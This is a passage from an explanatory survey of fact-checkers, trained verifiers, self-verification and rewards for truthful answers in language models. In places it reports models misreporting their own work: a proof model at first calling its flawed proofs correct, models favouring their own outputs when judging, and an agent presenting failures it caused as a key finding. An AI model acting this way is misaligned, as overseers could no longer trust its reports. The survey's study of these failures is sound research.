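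### Have the models stopped improving, or are the labels wrong?

Wrong labels limit a checker's score, as they do a lie detector's. In 2025 Seo and colleagues audited a sample from the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets and three others. They first removed statements that nobody could verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and statements that copied the document. They kept 1,749 of the remaining items, about half of which were supported by their documents.

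The team could not read every item closely, so they used models to find the suspicious ones. Four large models judged each claim and explained their verdicts. When a verdict disagreed with the human label, a language model ran three further checks on whether the explanation was complete, coherent and sound. Team members then examined the remaining 344 items by hand.

| Result of the examination | Items | Share of all 1,749 |
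|---|---|---|
| The original label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The item was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

When a model gave a convincing argument against the human label, the model was clearly wrong only one time in five. Many ambiguous items depended on missing context or on a word with several meanings. Others required outside knowledge, so the task is not quite as self-contained as its definition implies. For example, one article mentioned the "Red Devils", and a checker had to know that this is a nickname for Manchester United to judge whether the article supported a claim about United.

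Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of the nine checkers. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second to fifth, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. MiniCheck's macro F1 score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, and o1's rose from 72.7 to 85.4. The noisy labels had hidden a real difference between a small checker and a much larger model, and they may be hiding progress on the leaderboard in the same way.

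The size of the correction is less certain, because the audit could find a wrong label only if one of the four models disagreed with it. Each correction therefore moved the labels towards those models' answers. Seo and colleagues left the four out of the ranking but kept o1, which is from OpenAI, like two of the four, and may well judge some claims the same way. They also warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the full datasets. Errors that no model disagreed with are still in the data, and the selection process changed the mixture of items.

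The labeling errors were concentrated in certain datasets. In the ExpertQA sample, the number of unsupported items fell from 50 to 29 after the audit, as some turned out to be supported and others ambiguous. In the AggreFact-CNN sample, it fell from 47 to 21. Checkers may therefore appear weak at catching unsupported summaries partly because some summaries labeled unsupported contain no error. The wrong labels also make GauntletScore's lead on AggreFact-CNN harder to interpret, since a checker scores as much for agreeing with a wrong label as for catching a real mistake.

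Label errors at this rate would not fully explain the scores on ExpertQA. Of the 100 sampled items, 14 were ambiguous and at least 7 had been wrongly labeled unsupported. A perfect checker that disagreed with the original label on every wrongly labeled item and half the ambiguous ones would score 86%. Depending on the ambiguous items' original labels, as many as 21 labels could have been wrong, which would lower the score to 72%. Both figures are well above 60%. The rest of the gap could come from statements that nobody can verify, which the audit removed but the leaderboard may still include, from errors that no model disputed, or from current checkers being bad at this material.

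Two more results suggest that models still differ in ability. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved nearly every model in the audit, and o1 reached 88.7. The examples may have shown the models where annotators draw the line between support and near-support, in which case the gain came from better elicitation. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and structured data, o1 scored 75.1 with the examples and MiniCheck scored 59.3. The leaderboard excludes CoverBench and Hover, so its narrow range of scores is a poor guide to how checkers compare on evidence that requires several steps of reasoning.

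### Hallucination rates that come from a checker

Errors in a checker also affect the published figures on how often chatbots invent things. The software company Vectara asks models to summarize articles and scores each summary from 0 to 1 with its own checker, HHEM. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Hobbs and Hinson report that on October 22, 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

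It would be easy to conclude that newer models are less faithful to their sources, but the figures show only how often HHEM objects. The rate combines real hallucinations with false alarms:

reported rate = *h* × TNR + (1 − *h*) × (1 − TPR)

where *h* is the real share of summaries with a hallucination. A checker that wrongly rejected 10.5% of good summaries, as Reader A did with supported claims, would report a rate of 10.5% for a model that never hallucinated. HHEM must do better than that on GPT-4.1's summaries, since it flagged only 5.6% of them in total. But it need not do equally well on every model's summaries. GauntletScore wrongly rejected 35% of the supported claims in AggreFact-XSum, where the summaries paraphrase heavily, and only 5% in AggreFact-CNN. If HHEM has a similar weakness, a model that rewords its source more freely would get a higher hallucination rate without inventing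 anything. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of flagged and unflagged summaries from each model by hand.

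## How well do trained verifiers tell correct solutions from incorrect ones?

A verifier of worked solutions usually has to find mistakes without a document to compare the text with, whereas an evidence checker has one. Developers use verifiers to choose among several solutions, to reward a model during training and to flag wrong answers. A verifier that ranks solutions well can choose among them, but it also needs a sensible threshold to flag wrong answers.

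### Picking one solution out of many

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues had a language model write many solutions to each problem, scored them with a trained verifier, and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*N* selection. If each solution has an independent 10% chance of being correct, at least one of 32 solutions will be correct 97% of the time. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues note in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) that no verifier can help when none of the solutions is correct.

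A verifier with a high AUROC can still often fail to pick the correct solution, because that solution has to outscore every wrong one. With an AUROC of 0.9 and only one correct solution among the 32, the correct one gets the top score about 42% of the time, compared with 3% when choosing at random. The 42% figure assumes that the scores of correct and incorrect solutions follow normal distributions with equal variance.

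Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no verifier. The model attempts the problem many times, and a program takes the most common final answer. This works because correct solutions reach the same answer, while incorrect ones often reach different answers. It fails when most attempts make the same mistake, and a verifier could help in those cases.

### Training on answers, steps or written judgments

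The cheapest training signal is the outcome. A program compares each solution's final answer with the reference answer and labels the whole solution correct or incorrect. Montgomery and colleagues collected solutions to 32,000 mathematics problems from ten models and discarded the problems on which all ten were right or all ten were wrong. They then replaced the part of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score. For each pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, the main part of the training loss is

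loss = −ln σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻)

where *r*⁺ is the score of the correct solution, *r*⁻ is the score of the incorrect one, and σ is the same function as in the truth probes. If the correct solution scores 2.0 and the incorrect one 0.5, the loss is 0.20, and if the scores are the other way round, it is 1.70. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so a verifier can't reduce this loss just by becoming more lenient or more strict. It has to rank the solutions better.

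An outcome verifier can be very small. Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, attach one to the internal activations of a language model that runs on a phone. It closely resembles a truth probe, except that it evaluates a whole solution. However, outcome labels mark a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Step-level scoring addresses this weakness. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), people marked the individual steps of solutions, and the verifier learned to score each one. Such a verifier can show where a solution goes wrong, but labeling steps takes far more work. Developers must also decide how to combine the step scores. If a verifier gives every step a 0.98 probability of being correct, multiplying the probabilities gives a flawless five-step solution a score of 0.90 and a flawless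 20-step solution a score of 0.67. Using the lowest step score avoids this penalty for length, but then a solution with many slightly doubtful steps scores no lower than a solution with one.

A reasoning verifier, also called a generative verifier, writes out an analysis before it gives a verdict. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare two solutions and rate each from 0 to 10. They used reinforcement learning, which makes the responses that earn higher rewards more likely. Each rating *v* is converted into a probability, *p* = 0.1 + 0.08*v*, and the reward is ln *p* if the solution is correct and ln(1 − *p*) if it is wrong. A rating of 9 earns −0.20 for a correct solution and −1.71 for a wrong one, while a rating of 5 earns −0.69 either way. Because an unsure verifier does best with a middling rating, the reward encourages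 calibration as well as discrimination.

Before training, the model rated almost every solution highly. Training made it more accurate on every kind of pair, including pairs in which both solutions were wrong, which majority voting cannot detect if they share the same answer. A larger Qwen model then used the verifier to decide when to try again on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. It got 77% right and used a quarter fewer tokens than majority voting. When Garg and colleagues instead gave the verifier's comments to a model writing a final answer, accuracy rose by at most six points, or about two of the 30 problems AIME has each year.

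### Combining scores with votes

A high score for one unusual solution may be a mistake, so Montgomery and colleagues combined the scores with majority voting. In weighted voting, the program adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. In what they call pessimistic verification, it averages those scores and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rare answers:

value of an answer = average score − 0.5 × ln(*N*)/(*n* + 1)

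Here *N* is the number of solutions and *n* is the number that reached this answer. The table applies these rules to six invented solutions.

| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 0.70, 0.60 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Majority voting picks 12, best-of-*N* picks 9, and both combined methods pick 15. Montgomery and colleagues tested the methods on 32 solutions per problem from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, which the verifier had not been trained on.

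| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-*N* | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted voting | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Used alone, the verifier did worse than majority voting on all three mathematics tests. Combining the two gave the highest score on each test, but it added at most 2.5 points to voting, while voting itself added nearly 15 points on AIME 2025. A verifier improves on voting only if it can correct wrong majority answers while usually keeping the right ones.

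### Is it worth paying for written reasoning?

Reasoning verifiers use a lot of compute because they may write as much as the solver did. In October 2025 Montgomery and colleagues compared their scoring verifier with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning verifier. Writing 32 solutions to an AIME problem took about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. Scoring them added 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or 2%, while having Heimdall check each solution once added 3.1 × 10¹⁶, enough compute to write about 50 more solutions.

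Combining scores with votes beat Heimdall on AIME 2025 by 6.1 points with a budget of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per problem, and by 2.5 points with twice that budget. Heimdall moved ahead only above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, and only if it checked every solution more than once. With that much compute, the scoring method can write and score about 35 solutions. Beyond this point, extra solutions add little, so carefully checking the existing ones helps more. Heimdall's results also included a vote, so this comparison did not test reasoning against voting.

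The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of verifier design, because Heimdall has about 21 times as many parameters as the scoring verifier. That difference in size explains a good part of why Heimdall uses 76 times as much compute. A smaller reasoning verifier would use less, though it might also make more mistakes. The comparison does show that when the compute could instead go to more attempts at the problem, a fairly weak verifier that uses little compute can be a better choice than a strong one that uses much more.

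### Better solvers make mistakes that are harder to catch

A verifier that works well on one model's solutions may fail on another's. In September 2025, Zhou, Xu and colleagues, in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge solutions written by all 15 to 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 other questions. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The researchers prompted these general-purpose models to reason and then give a verdict, but did not train them as verifiers.

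Most verifiers accepted over 70% of correct solutions, and the share approached 100% for the strongest solvers. But they rejected a much smaller share of wrong solutions as the solver improved. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama 3.1 8B and 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, the rejection rates cover only problems that every solver got wrong at least once.

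If 600 of 1,000 solutions are correct, a verifier that accepts 95% of correct solutions accepts 570 of them. If it rejects 68% of the 400 incorrect solutions, it accepts the other 128, and 82% of the solutions it accepts are correct, compared with 60% without a verifier. If it rejects only 17%, it accepts 332 incorrect solutions, and the share is 63%. Strong solvers usually produce a higher share of correct solutions to begin with, and a lenient verifier then improves the share even less. If 90% of the solutions are correct, the verifier that rejects 17% of incorrect ones raises the share to 91%.

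Zhou and colleagues found that weak solvers often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. Strong solvers tend to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result looks like a good solution.

Some of the fall may come from leniency rather than worse discrimination, because the verifiers also accepted more of the correct solutions from stronger solvers. If they had accepted 95% of correct solutions from both solvers, the rejection rates would correspond to an AUROC of 0.93 for the weak solver and 0.69 for the strong one, assuming that scores for correct and incorrect solutions follow bell curves of equal width. If the share accepted had instead risen from 85% to 99%, the AUROC would have fallen only from 0.86 to 0.83, and a stricter threshold could reverse most of the fall in rejection rates. This is a reason to have verifiers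 give scores, since a plain "correct" or "incorrect" has no threshold to adjust.

The same effect makes verifiers more useful for weaker solvers. On 181 fairly easy problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma 2 27B. When GPT-4o filtered the solutions of both models, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. For the strongest solvers, GPT-4o was little more useful than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, because neither caught many of their mistakes.

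### When is checking easier than solving?

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is correct by multiplying. Many researchers expect solutions in general to be easier to check than to find, and hope that people or weaker models will be able to check the work of stronger ones. But a page of reasoning usually has no short test that settles whether it is correct, so someone checking it has to consider what the solution left out as well as what it contains.

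Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. This works on easy problems, but on harder ones the verifier more often gets the wrong answer and then rejects a correct solution. In a sample from the hard problems, the verifier had made such a mistake in 39% of the wrong rejections. Verifiers therefore accepted fewer correct solutions as problems got harder, while how often they rejected wrong ones showed no clear trend.

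Better solvers are generally better verifiers, as we would expect if verifiers check solutions by solving the problems themselves. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between a model's solving ability and its balanced accuracy as a verifier was above 0.9. But on hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 as solving ability rose. Using a more capable verifier may therefore not help on hard problems, where people most need the help.

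A second model can also supply evidence without judging the solution at all. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprising one model's answer is to another. The second model reads the answer, and a program records the probability it gives to each token, given the question and the tokens before it. The score is the perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p* over the answer's tokens)

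If the second model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the perplexity is 1.6. If it gives them 0.5 and 0.1, the perplexity is 4.5, which suggests a mistake. The method needs no labels or training, and it can catch errors that the first model makes with complete confidence.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The table gives averages for pairs in which the second model was over five points more accurate than the first.

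| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with a source text | TriviaQA without one | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model asked whether the answer is correct | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Second model's surprise at the answer | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Second model's uncertainty while reading it | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Variety in ten answers from the first model | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
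| Whether the second model's own answer matches | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

Surprise is a weak signal on GSM8K, where the answer comes after several lines of working. Having the second model solve the problem and comparing the answers gives the best signal there by a wide margin, which fits the finding that verifiers check by solving. This takes more computation, since the second model has to write its own solution. Asking these models whether an answer was correct was barely better than chance on three of the four tests.

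The second model doesn't have to be larger than the first. On MMLU, the surprise of Qwen2.5 7B separated correct from incorrect answers by OLMo 3 7B, a model of similar size from a different developer, with an AUROC of 0.896. It matters more that the two models make different mistakes. When the Qwen model read Mistral 7B's answers to TriviaQA questions, the AUROC fell to 0.42, worse than chance, although Mistral's own uncertainty gave 0.847. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that the two models share. They did not test a second model that was less accurate than the first, as it would be when supervising a stronger system.

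### Training a model to judge its own solutions

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) compared training a model to solve problems with training it only to judge solutions. For the judging-only training, the model attempted each problem eight times and a program checked the answers. The researchers dropped problems the model failed every time, and balanced the rest so that half the solutions were correct. They then rewarded the model only for judging its own solutions correctly.

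The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, and accuracy at judging solutions by a DeepSeek model.

| Qwen2.5 model | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
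| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve problems. They also wrote much shorter solutions, averaging 1,152 tokens instead of 4,458 at 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge recovered more often than the one trained to solve when continuing solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes.

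Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge helps with solving, but learning to solve doesn't help with judging. This holds better for the smaller models than for the largest, whose judging improved by 4.4 points after training to solve and by 5.0 after training to judge. The solving result is also less impressive for the smallest model, because training it to solve had helped little. With majority voting on MATH500, a set of competition problems, it scored 52.2% before any training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. The 7-billion-parameter model did worse on the 2025 AIME problems after training to judge, with 11.7% against 18.1%.

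It is also unclear how much discrimination improved. Before training, the smallest model's verdicts were less accurate than chance, so some of its 17-point gain may come from correcting a bias towards one verdict. Its verdicts did become useful for choosing among solutions, which is better evidence of improvement. After training, adding them to a majority vote on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, raised accuracy from 25.8% to 27.2%. Before training, adding them made no real difference there and lowered accuracy from 14.3% to 10.7% on a test of university-level science problems.

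Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the largest model its best average, 40.3%. All of these models are small, and the gains may not carry over to much larger ones or to subjects where answers can't be checked.

### Judging written proofs

Outcome labels don't help with judging a proof, because the statement to be proved is already known and only the argument matters. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a verifier that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to judge proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if fundamentally flawed. The verifier wrote an analysis and a score, and its reward was one minus the difference between its score and the mathematician's.

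Under this reward, a verifier that gives a 0 to a proof that deserves a 0 gets the full reward, even if the mistakes it reports don't exist. The team therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported mistakes exist and justify the score. Including the meta-verifier's rating in the reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, but didn't change the accuracy of the verifier's scores.

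The team then used the verifier to reward a model for writing proofs. At first, when this model assessed its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. To change this, the researchers made the self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of its analysis

A worthless proof that the model claims is perfect receives a reward of 0. The same proof with an accurate account of its flaws receives 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. The model therefore gains something by being honest about a failure, but much more by finding the flaws and fixing them.

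As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labeling by analyzing each proof many times and having the meta-verifier confirm any reported flaws. If each analysis had only a 5% chance of detecting a subtle flaw, and the analyses were independent, at least one of 64 would detect it 96% of the time. But if each also had a 2% chance of reporting a flaw in a correct proof, all 64 would find no flaws in that proof only 27% of the time. Repeated checking is therefore practical only if the meta-verifier filters out the false alarms, and even then it does not help with flaws that the verifier never recognizes.

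The finished model wrote and revised many proofs of each problem until one passed all 64 checks or it ran out of attempts. Human experts graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems it typically identified real flaws in its own proofs. These results are good evidence that the verifier works on competition problems, but they cover only 24 problems and do not give separate rates for accepting correct proofs and rejecting flawed ones.

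A formal proof checker uses no learned judgment. In Lean, the best-known one, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a programming language. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A proof with a gap fails however well the argument is written, and the same proof gets the same verdict every time. But someone has to supply every detail. Lean rejects a proof with a missing step even if any mathematician could fill it in, whereas DeepSeek's verifier could give it partial credit.

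Formal checking also doesn't establish that the formal statement means what the author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. One can therefore write a valid proof that *a* − *b* is never negative, which will mislead a reader who takes the minus sign in its usual sense. Checking that a statement was translated correctly is normally much easier than checking a long proof, but it still requires a person or a learned judge.

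### Preferring one's own work

Other models also favour their own work, as the DeepSeek model did with its proofs, and greater ability doesn't seem to prevent this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were as biased towards their own work as less capable ones, and sometimes more biased.

The harm from a verifier's bias toward its own writing depends on what it is comparing. If a model adds the same bonus to the score of everything it writes, best-of-*N* selection among its own solutions is unaffected because their order stays the same. With a fixed acceptance threshold, the bonus lets through more of the model's mistakes. The bias does the most harm when the model compares its work with someone else's. If a person's report deserves 0.8 and the model's own deserves 0.7, a bonus of 0.2 reverses the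 ranking.

A model can also approve its own mistakes without favoritism, because the misunderstanding that caused a mistake is still there when it checks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on regular tasks at the research group Epoch AI. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hiding who wrote a text would not help a verifier that misreads the experiment in the same way, though it may reduce favoritism. Models in the study by Hopkins and colleagues were better at spotting lies presented as another model's.

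## Does rewarding truthful answers make a model better at telling true from false?

Evidence checkers and verifiers judge text after a model has written it. Developers can also use these judgments as rewards in training, so that the model makes fewer false statements. Models trained this way make fewer errors, sometimes less than half as many. But a model can achieve this by getting better at recognizing its wrong answers or by answering less often, and most studies do not measure which happened.

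### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing is the better choice. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use it.

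A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, then

expected score for answering = *p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

The expected score for answering is above zero when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 1, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of 9, only above 90%. To set the threshold at *t*, an examiner chooses *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 75%, this formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2. If abstaining earns *a* points instead of zero, the threshold becomes (*k* + *a*)/(*k* + 1).

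Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in their instructions, as some school exams state the penalty for a wrong answer. One model could then do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains, and evaluators could check whether it does so.

A penalty cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. Kalai and colleagues show this for base models by linking the production of false statements to the ability to recognize them. They turn a base model into a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold, and test the classifier on a set that is half valid statements and half random errors. The share of the model's output that is false must then be at least about twice the classifier's error rate, provided that possible errors far outnumber valid statements and the model is well calibrated. For arbitrary facts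 such as birthdays, the bound depends on how many appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays do, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Rewards can turn such errors into abstentions.

### Fewer errors without better discrimination

Take a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, and train it to abstain on 40 of them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy on answered questions |
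|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Abstains on 40 questions at random | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50% |
| Abstains on 40 questions it would get wrong | 50 | 10 | 40 | 83% |

Random abstention removes 40% of the errors, although the model has learned nothing about which of its answers are wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is unchanged.

Even a rise in that accuracy doesn't prove that training improved discrimination. The original model may already have been less confident in its wrong answers, in which case a developer could have got the same result by having it answer only above a confidence threshold. A fair comparison has both models answer the same share of the questions (equal coverage), each choosing the ones it is most confident about. If the trained model is then more accurate, it either knows more or ranks its answers better. Comparing the AUROC of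 the two models' confidence measures the difference in ranking alone.

### Training on pairs of answers

Tian and colleagues introduced an early form of factuality training in 2023. The model writes several answers to a question, an automatic method such as FActScore rates them, and the model trains on pairs of a more accurate and a less accurate answer. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

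loss = −ln σ(β[ln(*b*_new/*b*_old) − ln(*w*_new/*w*_old)])

where *b* is the probability of the better answer and *w* that of the worse one, each under the new and the old version of the model. β sets how strongly a change in these probabilities affects the loss. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69, and it falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, applied this to Llama 3.1 8B after ordinary fine-tuning. They rated the answers with VeriScore, which extracts claims and checks them against search results. Accurate answers tended to be shorter, so they paired only answers of similar length to avoid training the model to be brief. The share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, but GPT-4o chose the new answers over the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

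The effect was smaller in Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. For Qwen3-8B, DPO lowered the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 53.4%, and the share of wrong short answers from 60.6% to 57.2%. One weakness of DPO is that researchers collect the pairs in advance, so they contain the original model's mistakes but not those it makes later in training. Neither paper's main results include an AUROC or a comparison at equal coverage, so they don't show whether DPO improved discrimination.

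### Plus one, zero, minus one

Online reinforcement learning avoids outdated pairs because the model writes new answers throughout training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the formula above, answering earns a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

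No one has to estimate the model's confidence for this to work. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the program computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive when the group's average reward is below zero, which happens when wrong answers outnumber right ones. In a group of two wrong answers and two abstentions, for example, the wrong answers have an advantage of −1 and the abstentions +1. If abstentions earned −1 too, all four advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. When trained with that two-valued reward, the model almost stopped abstaining.

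The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with web pages supplied as evidence. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 51% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
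| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

TruthRL abstained selectively. It gave 3.7 percentage points fewer right answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong answers than the model trained on the two-valued reward. Abstaining at random on 24% of the questions would have removed about 14 points of right answers. These two reductions correspond to an AUROC of about 0.87, assuming that TruthRL would have scored the same as the other model if it had always answered, and that confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width.

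The original model abstained too rarely to allow the same estimate, and Wei and colleagues report neither an AUROC nor a test at equal coverage. They argue that training made the model better at recognizing the limits of its knowledge. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, while some of the other trained models were wrong nearly every time. But the original model seems to have had part of this ability already. When the researchers sampled several of its answers to each question and took the most common one, they got fewer errors and more abstentions.

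Without the web pages, the share of wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, and the share of right answers fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%. The model evidently had not learned new facts, so the increase in right answers in the table probably comes from better use of the supplied pages.

A further experiment changed the reward for abstaining, which by the formula sets the threshold at 25%, 50% or 75%.

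| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining, but they scored the models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as zero. If an abstention counted as half a point, the model in the bottom row would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward for abstaining depends on how bad a wrong answer is for the user.

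The results also depend on the grader. When a simple rule-based grader replaced the language model that had graded the answers, the trained model answered 3.6% of the questions wrongly and practically none correctly, and abstained on the rest. This is probably because rigid rules reject correct answers in unexpected wording. If a model is right 60% of the time but the grader accepts only two thirds of its right answers, its chance of a reward is 40%. That is below the threshold, so abstaining becomes the better choice even on questions the model would usually get right. Grader errors can therefore shift the threshold unintentionally.

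Teaching abstention by example can also make a model abstain on questions it could answer. In one of the methods they tested, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if all were wrong, fine-tuned the model to reply "I don't know". A model trained this way on CRAG abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, although the original model had solved 83.0% of them. A model trained on CRAG with TruthRL solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

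### Rewarding long answers claim by claim

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and a single reward has to cover all of them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore for this, after cutting the time to check one answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. Their reward has three parts:

reward = *S*/(*n* + 1) + λ ln(1 + *S*) + μ*B*

*S* is the number of supported claims and *n* is the total number of claims. The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. *B* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Setting λ or μ to zero removes the part of the reward it weights. The table gives averages over six benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B.

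| Reward | Share supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |

Rewarding accuracy plus detail gave the best VeriScore results but the least popular answers, because the model had learned to add true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Including the preference part of the reward largely solved this problem.

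The number of supported claims rose while the number of unsupported ones halved, so caution alone can't explain these results. The model may have become better at telling which of its possible claims are true, or it may have learned to choose kinds of claims that are easier to get right. Having the model rate a fixed set of claims before and after training would help separate these explanations, but the main results include no AUROC. VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final grade, though with different underlying models, and no humans checked the answers.

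### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues tried a simpler reward. A program retrieves passages from web pages collected for each question, and a language model checks the whole answer against them. The answer earns 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, however many true claims the answer makes.

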